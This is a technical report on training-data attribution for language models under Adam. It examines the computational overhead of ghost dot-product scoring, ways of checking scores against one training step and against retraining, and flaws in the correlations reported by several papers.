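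Activation checkpointing doesn't suit methods that must keep intermediate results for the whole network. On SmolLM2-360M, ordinary training with checkpointing peaked at 4.6 GB. A method that finished each layer before moving on needed 4.9 GB, while one that kept everything until the end needed 6.5 GB. Selection in two passes also needed 4.9 GB but took 85% longer than ordinary training. An attribution program has the same problem if it must wait for the gradient-clipping factor before it can score any layer.

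### Published overheads

The table collects the published comparisons with ordinary training.

| Source | Model and task | Hardware and settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, first-order scores | One A100 with 80 GB, average of five runs | About normal speed |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, second-order scores | Same | About half of normal speed |
| Ding and colleagues | GPT-2 small, linearised Adam scores | One A100 with 80 GB, 16 texts of 1,024 tokens | 87.85 against 92.41 texts per second; 5,179.6 against 5,179.0 MB |
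| Ding and colleagues | GPT-2 small, separate gradients and Adam updates | Same | 25.58 texts per second; 12,965 MB |
| *Dr. Post-Training* | Three models with 0.36 to 3 billion parameters, selection in one pass | One A40, 8 texts of 512 tokens | From 1% less to 18% more time; 0.9 to 2.6 GB more memory |
| *OPUS* | GPT-2 Large and XL, selection | Several processors, 512 tokens scored per sequence | 4.7% more computation |

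### Is 95% of normal speed plausible?

Computing the scores of Ding and colleagues slowed training only slightly, to 95.1% of its normal speed. But if the program adds a query of the same length to a batch of 16, it processes 17 texts for every 16 it trains on, which alone should reduce the speed to 94%. Slightly more than 94% is possible because part of each step, such as the optimiser's update, takes the same time for any batch size. Even so, the reported speed leaves almost no time for the scoring itself.

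The operation counts predict a much larger slowdown. Over all the linear layers of GPT-2 small, the $T$-by-$T$ tables take about 416 billion operations per training text. Ordinary training takes about 760 billion for the same layers and another 116 billion for attention. If running time were proportional to the number of operations, the query and the tables together would reduce the speed to about 65% of normal. Multiplying by the query gradient first would reduce it to about 74%.

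Such counts are only a rough guide to time, but they agree fairly well with the benchmarks in *Dr. Post-Training*. By these counts, scoring with tables should take 28% as long as computing the weight gradients in ordinary training for the blocks of Llama-3.2-3B at 512 tokens, and it took 25%. For TinyLlama, the prediction is 42% and the measurement is 55%.

A program could come close to 94% by forming each gradient and reusing it for the update, by scoring only a few layers, or by using a short query. Wang and colleagues claim that first-order scoring runs at about normal speed, but it is similarly unclear how, because their rule would use $T$-by-$T$ tables for the largest layers. Near-normal speed is achievable, but a developer who implements the formulas literally for texts of 1,024 tokens shouldn't expect it.

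The memory figures are also surprising, because scoring raised the peak by only 0.6 MB. A query of 1,024 tokens should add at least 130 MB for the inputs of the linear layers, even in 16-bit numbers. In *Dr. Post-Training*, one extra text of half that length added between 0.9 and 2.6 GB, though to larger models. The query may have taken one of the sixteen places in the batch, which would keep memory use the same. The program would then train on 15 texts in the time it normally takes for 16, which is again 94% of the normal speed, but this would still leave no time for scoring.

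### Comparing the speed-ups

Wang and colleagues achieved a speed-up of more than 30 times over their naive version. The figures from Ding and colleagues imply a speed-up of only 3.4 times, although both groups used GPT-2 small on the same type of processor.

The difference comes mainly from the naive versions. Processing sixteen texts one at a time should take at most about sixteen times as long as processing them together, and usually less, since a single text of 1,024 tokens already keeps a graphics processor fairly busy. The 3.6-fold slowdown that Ding and colleagues measured for their naive version fits this estimate, but the more than 30-fold slowdown that Wang and colleagues measured is too large if they used the same batch of 16 as in their training runs. In that case, their naive version must have done additional work, perhaps by recomputing the query's gradient for every training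 example.

The baseline of Ding and colleagues also seems to store sixteen full gradients at once, which is unnecessary. A program that computes the gradients one layer at a time, discarding each layer's gradients after use, never holds more than 2.5 GB of gradients on this model. A fair test of the ghost method would use such a program as the baseline.

### The 4.7% of OPUS

*OPUS* has low overhead because it scores only 512 tokens of each sequence. The GPT-2 Large run has 32 candidates per step, so it scores 16,384 tokens. If it keeps half the candidates, it trains on 393,216 tokens, and the ratio of scored to trained tokens is about 4%. Scoring eight query sequences of 512 tokens as well would raise this to 5%, so the reported 4.7% is plausible for this run.

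The sequences in the GPT-2 XL run are a quarter as long, so by the same calculation the overhead should be about four times as high. Scoring the candidates in full would more than double the computation, because the program would run forward and backward passes on twice as many tokens as it trains on. The 4.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to the overhead of attribution, which has to cover whole texts.

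### Training on many processors

Large models train on hundreds or thousands of processors, so tests on a single processor leave several sources of overhead unmeasured. The first is the query, because if each processor handles two texts and also needs its own copy of the query, it processes three texts instead of two. The benchmark with batches of two, where selection took 21% to 47% longer, is probably a better guide to this case than the one with batches of eight.

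Alternatively, one processor could compute the query's gradient and send it to the others. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a gradient in 32-bit numbers takes 32 GB, so this means sending about as much data at every step as the training gradient. Whether this slows down training depends on the network between the processors and how much of its capacity is unused.

The effect of scoring on timing is also unknown. Training programs usually start exchanging one layer's gradient between processors while they compute the next layer's. If scoring delays each gradient, every processor may have to wait. But if the processors already spend time waiting for data, scoring could run during those gaps and add no time. A test on one processor can't measure either effect.

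The best order of multiplication can also change when a program splits long texts across processors, so that each holds only some of the tokens. Building $T$-by-$T$ tables then requires combining every part of the training text with every part of the query. If the program computes the query gradient first, each processor can score its own tokens, and the program only has to add up one number per processor. However, Adam's running averages may also be spread over the processors. To scale the query gradient, each processor then needs either the pieces of the gradient that match its averages or the averages it is missing.

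Runs on several processors have so far provided little evidence about the overhead. *OPUS* trained on several processors, but with the shortened texts. *Dr. Post-Training* used four H200 processors to train a model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, where generating the answers took so long that scoring added relatively little time. It processed two answers at a time on each processor with scoring and four without, possibly because scoring needed the memory.

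A developer can measure the overhead by running a few hundred steps with and without scoring on the real cluster. Both runs should use the same batch size and text lengths, and the comparison should be in training tokens per second, excluding query tokens. The developer can also time a third run that includes the queries but skips the scoring, to separate the time spent processing the extra texts from the time spent computing inner products.

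## Checking the scores against one real training step

The unit test described earlier checks that a program computes its formula correctly. It can't check whether the formula predicts how a training step changes the query loss, because both sides of the test are computed from the same gradients without taking a step. Checking the prediction requires taking a real step and measuring the change in query loss.

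### The one-step test

The program saves its state, trains on a single example for one step, measures the query loss and restores the saved state. Repeating this for a sample of examples gives real loss changes to compare with the scores.

```
at a chosen step, just before the real update:
    save the parameters, m, v and the step count

    take an optimiser step with every gradient set to zero
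    base = query loss
    restore everything

    for each example i in the sample:
        take an optimiser step on example i's gradient alone
        real[i] = base - query loss
        restore everything

compare real[i] with score[i]
```

The step with zero gradients is there because Adam's momentum and weight decay move the parameters even when the gradient is zero. Subtracting their effect leaves what the example itself did, so the scores should leave out the history term as well. (In PyTorch the gradients have to be actual zeros, since its optimisers skip parameters that have no gradient.)

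Within one step, the subtraction shifts every result by the same amount, so it can't affect a correlation computed within that step, but it matters when the sample covers several steps. Suppose the momentum lowers the query loss by 0.009 at one step and raises it by 0.009 at another, while the examples themselves change it by about 0.001. A score that includes the history term will then correlate almost perfectly with the unsubtracted loss changes, even if it doesn't distinguish between examples from the same step.

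Dropout should be off during the test, or the query loss will change at random. Gradient clipping should also be off, or should scale the gradient by the same factor as in the real batch. If the gradients are mostly noise, a single example's gradient is about four times as long as the average of sixteen, so the usual clipping threshold would shrink gradients in the test that it leaves unchanged in training.

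The last setting is numerical precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart, so an update of 0.0001 to such a weight is lost to rounding. Even in 32-bit arithmetic, a loss of about 3 can only change in increments of about 0.0000002. The test should use 32-bit arithmetic throughout, or 64-bit if the learning rate is very small.

The test takes little computation. Each example needs a forward and a backward pass, plus a forward pass for the query, which is equivalent to about four forward passes if the texts are equally long. A sample of 200 examples therefore takes about as much computation as 17 ordinary training steps with batches of 16, plus the time for the optimiser and for copying the saved state, which is 1.5 GB for GPT-2 small. Each further query adds only one forward pass per example, because it can share the same updates.

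The examples don't have to come from the current batch, as long as the program computes their scores at the same parameters and with the same optimiser state. A random sample is best for measuring the correlation, but it will probably miss the few top-ranked examples. Those are the ones a developer will act on, so it makes sense to test some of them separately.

### One example alone, or one example removed

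The test measures what the step would have done if the batch had contained only example $i$. A developer may care more about the effect of removing example $i$ from the full batch. To measure that, the program takes the step with the full batch, restores the starting state, takes the step again without example $i$, and compares the two query losses.

The second version should still divide by the original batch size. If the program divides the remaining fifteen gradients by 15 instead of 16, their weight goes up, and for SGD the test measures

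$$\frac{\eta}{16}\; g_q \cdot (g_i - \bar g),$$

where $\eta$ is the software's learning rate and $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the other fifteen. An example that is exactly as helpful as the rest would then seem to have no effect.

With SGD and a small learning rate, the two tests agree apart from the factor of 16. With Adam, they can disagree completely at the first step. In the earlier example, that step moved a parameter no further with two gradients together than with either one alone.

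Later in the run, the difference depends on the batch size and on $\beta_2$, because a lone example puts its own large squared gradient into Adam's denominator. For mostly noisy gradients and batches of 16, this shrinks an ordinary example's update by less than 1% with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, but by 24% with $\beta_2 = 0.95$. Updates from examples with larger gradients shrink by a larger percentage, which can change the ranking, so with large batches or a low $\beta_2$ the removal test better reflects what happened in training. However, the effects it measures are about a sixteenth as large, so they are easier to lose in rounding errors.

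Wang and colleagues ran a test that needs more computation but covers the cases in between. They took the batch of 16 at step 3,500 of their GPT-2 run and estimated each example's Shapley value for the step from 1,000 random orderings. For each example, they averaged how much the outcome changed when it was added to the ones before it. At a learning rate of 0.0006, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.99 with these estimates. At 0.005, far above normal for pretraining, the correlation was 0.79. But these were SGD steps, so we can't tell from them how well the scores describe a run with Adam.

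### The correlations reported for Adam

Ding and colleagues compared their scores with explicit one-step Adam updates, apparently from one example at a time. The two numbers in the paper's summary, above 0.99 for the new method and about 0.11 for SGD scores, almost certainly come from different tests, although they look like results of the same one. The table lists the comparisons separately. The full Adam score is the version before linearisation, and correlations are Pearson unless marked.

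| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Full Adam score and real change in loss | 0.999 |
| The same, for learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$ | above 0.96 |
| SGD score and real change in loss under Adam | 0.843 |
| Linearised and full Adam score | 0.980 |
| Linearised and full Adam score, 50 examples from the first ten steps | 0.750 (rank correlation 0.846) |
| Scores from separate SGD and Adam runs | probably 0.11 |

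The 0.999 is less impressive than it looks. Let $u_i$ be the distance that a real Adam step on example $i$ moves the parameters. The query loss then falls by

$$\ell(w_t, q) - \ell(w_t - u_i, q) \;=\; g_q \cdot u_i \;-\; \tfrac12\, u_i^\top H u_i \;+\; \dots$$

The full Adam score is $g_q \cdot u_i$, the first term on the right, computed from the very update that the test applies. Only the curvature of the query loss can separate the two, and halving the learning rate halves its relative size. So a near-perfect correlation is what we should expect from any correct program with a small learning rate. Wang and colleagues' test shows the same dependence on step size. When they doubled the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0006, the typical error of their scores rose from about 0.0003 to 0.0012, four times as much, as it should if curvature is the cause. (At 0.005 it was only 0.0017, far less than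 this pattern predicts.)

The comparison also can't test the fixed-state assumption, since the real update starts from the same frozen averages and also squares a single example's gradient. If that poorly describes what an example does inside a batch, the scores and the real update share the error.

The 0.999 also belongs to a score that is expensive to compute. The full score requires every example's gradient, which is what the ghost method is supposed to avoid. The cheap score is the linearised one, and Ding and colleagues compare it only with the full score, never with the real change in loss. We can partly fill this gap, because two high correlations limit the third. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation of the linearised score with the full one and $r_{23}$ that of the full score with the real change, then the correlation of the linearised score with the real change lies within

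$$r_{12}\, r_{23} \;\pm\; \sqrt{(1 - r_{12}^2)(1 - r_{23}^2)} .$$

With 0.980 and 0.999, this gives a range of 0.97 to 0.99, provided that both comparisons used the same examples. This range is still very good, and it is the one to quote for the lower-compute method.

The same calculation gives 0.72 to 0.78 for the first ten steps, if we assume that the full score is as accurate there as elsewhere. These values do little to bound the error of the approximation, although Ding and colleagues describe them as a worst case that does. The correlation comes from only 50 examples, so the sampling uncertainty alone runs from about 0.60 to 0.85. Parameters with rare gradients can also cause large errors at any point in the run.

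### How bad are SGD scores under Adam?

The 0.843 correlation for SGD scores is more informative than the 0.999, because the SGD formula doesn't guarantee agreement with an Adam step. It measures how much Adam's rescaling changes the differences between examples. The paper's introduction gives 0.74 for what seems to be the same comparison. That number may come from another learning rate, since the SGD correlation varied across the learning rates tested, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

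The source of the 0.11 is less clear. The abstract and introduction present it as the correlation between SGD scores and true contributions under Adam, but the 0.843 measures that correlation. The retraining result has its own number, so the only remaining candidate is a scatter plot for which the text gives no correlation. The text describes the plot as a comparison of scores from independent SGD and Adam runs, while the caption says it shows SGD scores failing to recover the true effect under Adam.

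If the text is right, the 0.11 doesn't measure the error of using the SGD formula in an Adam run. Two separate runs soon have different parameters, and an example's gradient depends on the parameters, so the scores would disagree even if both formulas were perfect. Finding out how much of the disagreement is due to the optimiser would require a comparison of two Adam runs that differ only in their random seed, which Ding and colleagues don't report.

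The choice between the two correlations matters a lot in practice. If scores and real effects were normally distributed, scores with a correlation of 0.84 would correctly place an example above or below average 82% of the time. With a correlation of 0.11, they would do so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Wang and colleagues are more positive about SGD scores. In Remark 7 of the later (2025) version of their paper, they repeat that the ghost method doesn't extend directly to Adam, but add that SGD scores have "proved to be effective" as a substitute. Ding and colleagues cite this remark as a discussion of the limited accuracy of SGD scores and omit the claim that they are effective.

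The evidence behind the remark is all indirect, since Wang and colleagues used SGD steps in every direct check of their scores. The scores were useful, for instance for filtering the training data, which supports the substitute. Wang and colleagues also trained an image classifier with Adam on 1,000 pictures, a tenth of them mislabelled, and used several methods to find the errors. Given a random pair of pictures, one mislabelled and one correctly labelled, their first-order scores pick out the mislabelled one with a probability of 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Influence functions reached 0.65, and the best method, which uses each picture's nearest neighbours, reached 0.76.

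These results fit a correlation of 0.84 quite well. Someone discarding the worst sixth of a dataset can tolerate scores that misplace many examples near the middle, so SGD scores seem acceptable for coarse filtering. For a claim about a particular document, I would want the Adam correction, since it adds little computation once the program has the query's gradient.

### Warning signs and remedies

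The test is more useful if it covers a few learning rates and a few points in the run, because different mistakes produce different patterns. The slope in the table comes from fitting a straight line to the real changes plotted against the scores. It should be close to 1 if the scores are not divided by the batch size.

| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong negative correlation | The formula has the opposite sign | Flip the scores |
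| High correlation, slope far from 1 | A constant factor, such as Adam's 0.1 for new gradients | Fix it if the totals matter; the ranking is fine |
| Worse at high learning rates | Curvature of the query loss | Add the second-order term |
| Worse at very low learning rates | Rounding | Use 64-bit numbers |
| Poor at every learning rate | The formula doesn't fit the optimiser, or the program has a bug | Run the unit test, then correct for the optimiser |
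| Poor only at the start of the run | Adam's averages are still young | Start scoring later |
| High Pearson correlation, low rank correlation | A few examples with huge scores | Look at these examples individually |

Starting later usually loses little. In Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 run, the learning rate rose from near zero to its maximum over the first 2,000 steps. If the rise was linear, the first 100 steps moved the model about as far as two or three steps at the full rate. The program can leave out those 100 steps, or the whole 2,000-step warm-up if the test results are still poor after them. But in a run that uses each document once, the documents from the skipped steps will have no score. The program should mark their scores as missing, because a score of zero would rank them above every document that seems harmful. A developer who needs scores for them can use the version of the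 Adam correction with the updated average, which works from the first step.

Rank correlation matters because attribution scores tend to be very uneven. Wang and colleagues found that most documents in their GPT-2 run had scores near zero and a few had much higher ones. One such document can produce a high Pearson correlation by itself:

| Example | Score | Real effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
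| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 |
| E | 100 | 100 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.999, although the scores put A to D in reverse order. The rank correlation is 0. Ding and colleagues give only Pearson correlations for the comparisons with real loss changes, so a few extreme examples could have inflated them. Rank correlation, however, counts a swap between two irrelevant documents as much as a swap near the top. A developer who will read only the first twenty results should also check how many of the twenty largest real effects are among them.

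The one-example test can overstate the linearised score's error for examples with very large gradients. For a parameter late in a run with $\hat v_{t-1} = 1$, no momentum and the default settings, an example with a gradient of 100 would, on its own, enlarge Adam's denominator so much that the linearised score is 3.3 times too large. In a batch of 16 whose other gradients cancel out, the average gradient is only 6.25, and the same score is just 2% too large. So if the examples with the highest scores fall far below the line in the one-example test, the next step is to remove each of them from its real batch. If their scores are still too large, the linearised score overstates their effect in the run itself.

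## Checking the scores against retraining

A score can predict an example's effect on one training step almost perfectly and still mispredict its effect on the finished model. The example slightly changes the parameters at that step, and every later gradient depends on them, so later training may erase or amplify its effect. To find out what would have happened without the example, a developer has to remove it and continue training.

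### How a change spreads through later steps

Suppose an SGD run leaves out example $i$ at step $t$. The parameters after that step then differ from the real ones by $\delta_{t+1} = \eta_t\, g_i$. At a later step $s$, the difference changes the batch gradient by about $H_s \delta_s$, where $H_s$ is the Hessian of the batch's summed loss. The step subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, so

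$$\delta_{s+1} \;\approx\; \delta_s - \eta_s H_s \delta_s \;=\; (I - \eta_s H_s)\, \delta_s .$$

Every further step multiplies the difference by another such factor. After $T$ steps in total, removing the example has raised the query loss by about

$$\eta_t\; g_q^{(T)} \cdot \big[(I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{t+1} H_{t+1})\big]\, g_i .$$

Hara and colleagues derived this formula in 2019 and called it SGD-influence. The one-step score is $\eta_t\, g_q^{(t)} \cdot g_i$. It omits the product in square brackets and uses the query's gradient at step $t$ instead of at the end of training.

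Because of the product, two examples with the same one-step score can differ almost 200-fold in how far they move the final parameters. If an example pushes the parameters in a direction of high curvature, where $\eta_s H_s$ multiplies a vector by 0.1, only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of the push is left after 50 more steps. In a direction of low curvature, where the factor is 0.001, about 95% is left. In directions where the loss curves downwards, the push grows.

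### Removing one example and rerunning the rest

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng and colleagues test scores that include this product. I will call these unrolled scores. For the ground truth, they leave one example out of one training step, rerun the remaining steps with the same batches in the same order, and measure the change in the final query loss. They then compute the rank correlation between these changes and the scores.

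| Model and training data | Steps | Examples removed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network (MLP), handwritten digits | 78 | 200 | 500 |
| Convolutional network (CNN), handwritten digits | 78 | 200 | 500 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 48 | 50 | 256 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 64 | 50 | 256 |

The step counts follow from the dataset and batch sizes. All four runs are very short compared with pretraining, which usually takes many thousands of steps. The GPT-2 run passes over its data three times, so an example missing from one step is still used in two others.

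### Carrying a change through Adam's averages

The product formula assumes SGD. With AdamW, removing an example also changes the running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, which then affect later steps even if no later gradient changes. AdamW-influence, the method of Deng and colleagues, therefore tracks the differences in the parameters ($\delta w$), the average gradient ($\delta m$) and the average squared gradient ($\delta v$).

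At the step that omits the example, the batch gradient changes by $\delta G_t = -g_i / B$, where $B$ is the batch size. At every later step it changes by $\delta G_t = H_t\, \delta w_t$, with $H_t$ now the Hessian of the batch's average loss. The averages follow Adam's own rules:

$$\delta m_t = \beta_1\, \delta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, \delta G_t, \qquad \delta v_t = \beta_2\, \delta v_{t-1} + 2(1-\beta_2)\, G_t\, \delta G_t .$$

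The factor $2 G_t$ appears because $v$ averages squares. With hats for the usual early-step correction, $\lambda$ for weight decay and $\epsilon$ ignored, the parameters then change by

$$\delta w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta_t \lambda)\, \delta w_t \;-\; \eta_t \left( \frac{\delta \hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}} - \frac{\hat m_t\, \delta \hat v_t}{2\, \hat v_t^{3/2}} \right).$$

The score is $g_q^{(T)} \cdot \delta w_T$, which is positive for a helpful example. It includes the roughly nine tenths of a gradient's weight that act after the step where it is computed, and the lasting effect of a large gradient on Adam's denominator.

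Running these equations separately for every example would take too long. Deng and colleagues work backwards from the end of training and build up a matrix that converts a change in the three quantities at a given step into a change in the final parameters. They use the same matrix for every example in that step. They also replace the Hessian with an average of outer products $g_z g_z^\top$ over the batch, so multiplying by it requires only inner products with the examples' gradients.

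For a model with $p$ parameters, the matrix has $p$ rows and $3p$ columns, three times as many entries as the SGD version needs. For GPT-2 small, it would take about 185,000 TB. AdamW-influence also has to save the batch gradient, both averages and every example's gradient at every step. With batches of 32 and 32-bit numbers, that is about 17 GB per step, or 0.8 TB for 48 steps. The ghost dot-product avoids storing per-example gradients.

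Random projection doesn't suit Adam's separate scaling of each parameter, so Deng and colleagues compute scores using only a random subset of parameters, called a mask, and average the scores over ten masks. Each mask has 512 parameters for GPT-2 and 256 for Llama. If these counts apply to the whole model and not to each layer, the Llama scores use at most 2,560 of about a billion parameters.

### Results for AdamW and SGD

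The table shows the rank correlations with the ground truth for models trained with AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| MLP | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| MLP | 0.0001 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| MLP | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| MLP | 0.000001 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| CNN | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| CNN | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| CNN | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
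| CNN | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| CNN | 0.000001 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00005 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

AdamW-influence is more accurate in every row, and for the two language models it roughly doubles the correlation. The CNN at 0.001 has the largest relative gain, 500%, but this gain matters least because a correlation of 0.09 is still nearly useless.

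When Deng and colleagues trained the MLP and the CNN with SGD instead, the order reversed. At a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence scored 0.71 for the MLP and 0.81 for the CNN, while AdamW-influence scored 0.05 and 0.04. Each formula works when it matches the optimiser used in training.

The high correlations call for some caution because they come from runs in which the model hardly changed. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 78 steps at 0.000001 move it by less than about 0.0001. Deng and colleagues mostly used a learning rate of 0.001 for their own data-selection experiments on the digits, and at that rate even AdamW-influence reached correlations of only 0.21 and 0.09. In the Llama runs, the learning rate probably never exceeded two thirds of the value listed in the table, because it was set to rise over 100 steps and 512 examples in batches of 8 make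 only 64. The GPT-2 results are more encouraging because their learning rates, 0.00001 to 0.0001, are realistic for continued training.

### Where the remaining error comes from

Deng and colleagues split the error of SGD-influence on the MLP into three parts: the reduction in error from switching to AdamW-influence, the remaining error in the predicted parameter change, and everything else, such as rounding and the curvature of the query loss. Once the optimiser matched, nearly all the remaining error was in the predicted parameter change. The optimiser mismatch made up a larger share of the error at low learning rates and near the end of training, where the other errors are small.

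They attribute the error in the parameters to the first-order expansion, which treats each update as a straight line. But the gap they measure also includes error from replacing the Hessian and, for the larger models, from the masks. The expansion also can't explain why, in the reverse test, the correlation of SGD-influence for the CNN fell from 0.81 to 0.60 when the learning rate dropped from 0.001 to 0.0001, since smaller steps should make the expansion more accurate. The cause might be rounding in the measured losses or the mask.

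Still, the learning rate and the number of remaining steps affect the scores' accuracy. On both small networks, the error in the parameters grew with the learning rate and shrank as the removed example came closer to the end of training. For examples in the last few steps, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested. The two factors also reinforce each other. With longer texts, doubling the GPT-2 run from 48 to 96 steps cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but barely changed it at 0.00001 (0.81 against 0.79).

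Retraining to find out which scores are unreliable is expensive, so Deng and colleagues derive an estimate from the original run. For parameter $k$ at step $t$, the new error is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_t \left( \frac{|\delta w_t|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,k}}} + \frac{(H_t\, \delta w_t)_k^2}{\hat v_{t,k}} \right).$$

The first part of the error comes from the curvature of the gradients, and the second comes from Adam's running average of squared gradients. Adding up the errors over the later steps estimates the example's total error and requires one extra product with the Hessian per step. On the MLP and the CNN, the estimate's rank correlation with the true size of the error was between 0.83 and 0.89 over 4,992 examples.

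This is of limited use for judging a particular score, because the estimate concerns the final parameters, and an error in them affects a query only if it lies along the query's gradient. Part of the correlation may also reflect the number of remaining steps, since examples from early in the run have larger errors. It would help to know how well the estimate works among examples from the same step.

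### MathaMAGICal: long runs and short windows

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested an unrolled score on longer runs. They trained language models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch, half on web text and half on synthetic arithmetic. The queries were problems that add first and then multiply, an order that never occurred in training.

MAGIC, a method from Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the first-order effect exactly for a given query, without masks or a simplified Hessian. It carries one vector backwards through training, which contains the sensitivity of the final query loss to the parameters and to Adam's averages. At each step, an example's score is the inner product of its gradient and a vector derived from the carried one, so in principle a program could compute the score from activations and output gradients. However, MAGIC has to recreate the earlier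 states of the run and needs a separate backward sweep for each query. Its scores have the opposite sign from the ones in this report, so harmful examples get positive values.

The method failed over the full run of the 86-million-parameter model. The carried vector grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and after 30,518 steps 44.7% of the scores had overflowed. This is roughly as expected, since a vector growing by 0.5% per step exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number after about 18,000 steps. Limiting the vector's size prevented the overflow, but the scores' correlation with retraining was only 0.17 in one run and 0.22 in another. Each correlation comes from only 12 retrainings, too few to distinguish a useless score from a moderately good one.

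The scores matched retraining much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues trained for 100 steps from a saved checkpoint, then retrained from the same checkpoint with a random 1% of the text blocks removed. They repeated this 48 times for each of four stages of the larger model. The median rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.99 at three stages and 0.86 at the stage where the model first solved some of the problems. On the smaller model with batches of 256, correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 for 100 steps, then fell to 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. The correlation was also high, at 0.84, for a short window with Muon.

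The learning rate in these windows was 0.0002, higher than any Deng's group used for GPT-2, yet the best correlations were also higher. This suggests that masks and the simplified Hessian cause a good part of the error in AdamW-influence. But the tests differ in other ways too, since removing 256 blocks at once averages out errors in individual scores.

The scores were specific to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed only the batch size, the optimiser or a damping constant, the rankings of the same blocks had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Broader patterns were stable. Worked examples and isolated arithmetic facts were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, at more than twice their share of the data in most windows. To test whether these types of data mattered overall, the group deleted each type in turn and trained for eight passes over the rest.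 Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Without isolated facts, it solved 126. The worked examples also had the same format as the test. The evidence that worked examples matter is therefore much stronger than the evidence about any particular block.

### What this implies for one-step scores

None of these experiments tests the linearised Adam score. Ding and colleagues checked their scores only against single steps, and both AdamW-influence and MAGIC include the later steps that the linearised score leaves out.

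Some of the results probably carry over. Few steps remain near the end of a run, so an Adam-corrected one-step score should rank the examples of a batch almost as well as AdamW-influence does. The same holds when the learning rate is so low that the product of matrices stays close to the identity, provided the score counts the gradient's full weight. The digit-recognition runs are a less clear case because they used $\beta_2 = 0.95$, for which the linearised score drops a sizeable variance correction.

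There is little reason to trust a one-step score to predict the effect of removing examples from early in a long run. Lee and colleagues also tried plain inner products of gradients at the start of each window. Their correlations with retraining were between −0.08 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same removals. The inner products looked plausible, with arithmetic scored as helpful and web text as harmful. But they lacked Adam's scaling and came from a single checkpoint, so we can't tell how much of the gap a properly accumulated, Adam-corrected score would close.

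### Shapley values from repeated training

Ding and colleagues also used retraining to argue that an example's value depends on the optimiser. They estimated Shapley values by training on many random subsets of the data, once with SGD and once with Adam, and treated these values as ground truth. The two sets of values had a Pearson correlation of 0.058 and a rank correlation of 0.047.

But the values are estimates, and the paper reports no repeat with the same optimiser. If two independent estimates under SGD have a correlation of $r_S$, and two under Adam have $r_A$, random errors reduce the correlation we observe to about

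$$r_{\text{observed}} \;\approx\; r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_S\, r_A}.$$

If $r_S = r_A = 0.8$, the observed correlation of 0.058 would mean a true correlation of 0.07, and the conclusion would still hold. If both were 0.05, even identical true values would produce a correlation of only 0.05.

The second case occurs in practice. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) estimated Shapley values for pictures in a training set of 2,000, using a small convolutional network trained with Adam. It repeated the calculation five times with the same 50,000 subsets, changing only the random seeds for training. The average rank correlation between repeats was about 0.038, slightly below what Ding's group found between different optimisers. For leave-one-out retraining it was about 0.001. The 50,000 subsets allow only about 25 measurements per picture, and one picture's effect on accuracy is tiny compared with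 the variation between seeds.

Retraining doesn't always produce such noisy values. Ghorbani and Zou's *Data Shapley* (2019), which introduced the estimator that Ding's group used, found correlations of 0.98 to 0.995 with exact Shapley values, though only for logistic regression on 4 to 14 data points. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025), rankings from logistic regression and from a small neural network had average correlations between 0.62 and 0.82 on four tabular datasets. Ding and colleagues don't state the model, dataset or number of subsets for their comparison, so we can't tell which case it resembles. Their values may also be less noisy than Wang and Jia's because they measured changes in loss, which are finer than changes in accuracy. Repeating the Adam estimate with new seeds would show how noisy it is.

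Until then, the tests with matched and mismatched formulas are better evidence that the optimiser matters. They compare each score with retraining in the same run, so differences between runs can't produce the result.

*Local Shapley* (2026) directly compared in-run scores with retrained Shapley values for SGD. It trained a small graph network to classify 2,708 scientific papers, using 1,708 of them as training data. The in-run scores had a rank correlation of 0.317 with the retrained values, and adding the second-order correction raised it only to 0.319. That correction accounts for overlap between examples in a batch, but not for their effect on later steps. Errors in the scores explain only part of the disagreement, because the retrained values are noisy and describe an average over many training runs, while Wang and colleagues designed the in-run score to describe a single run.

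### Testing a run of one's own

A developer can combine the two approaches by removing small groups of examples and rerunning a limited number of steps.

```
choose a step t and a number of steps K
save the parameters, optimiser state, data order and random seeds

train K steps;                  base   = query loss
restore; train K steps again;   repeat = query loss

for each random group of examples from these K steps:
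    restore
    train K steps with the group's gradients set to zero,
        still dividing by the original batch size
    real[group] = query loss - base

compare real[group] with the sum of the group's scores
```

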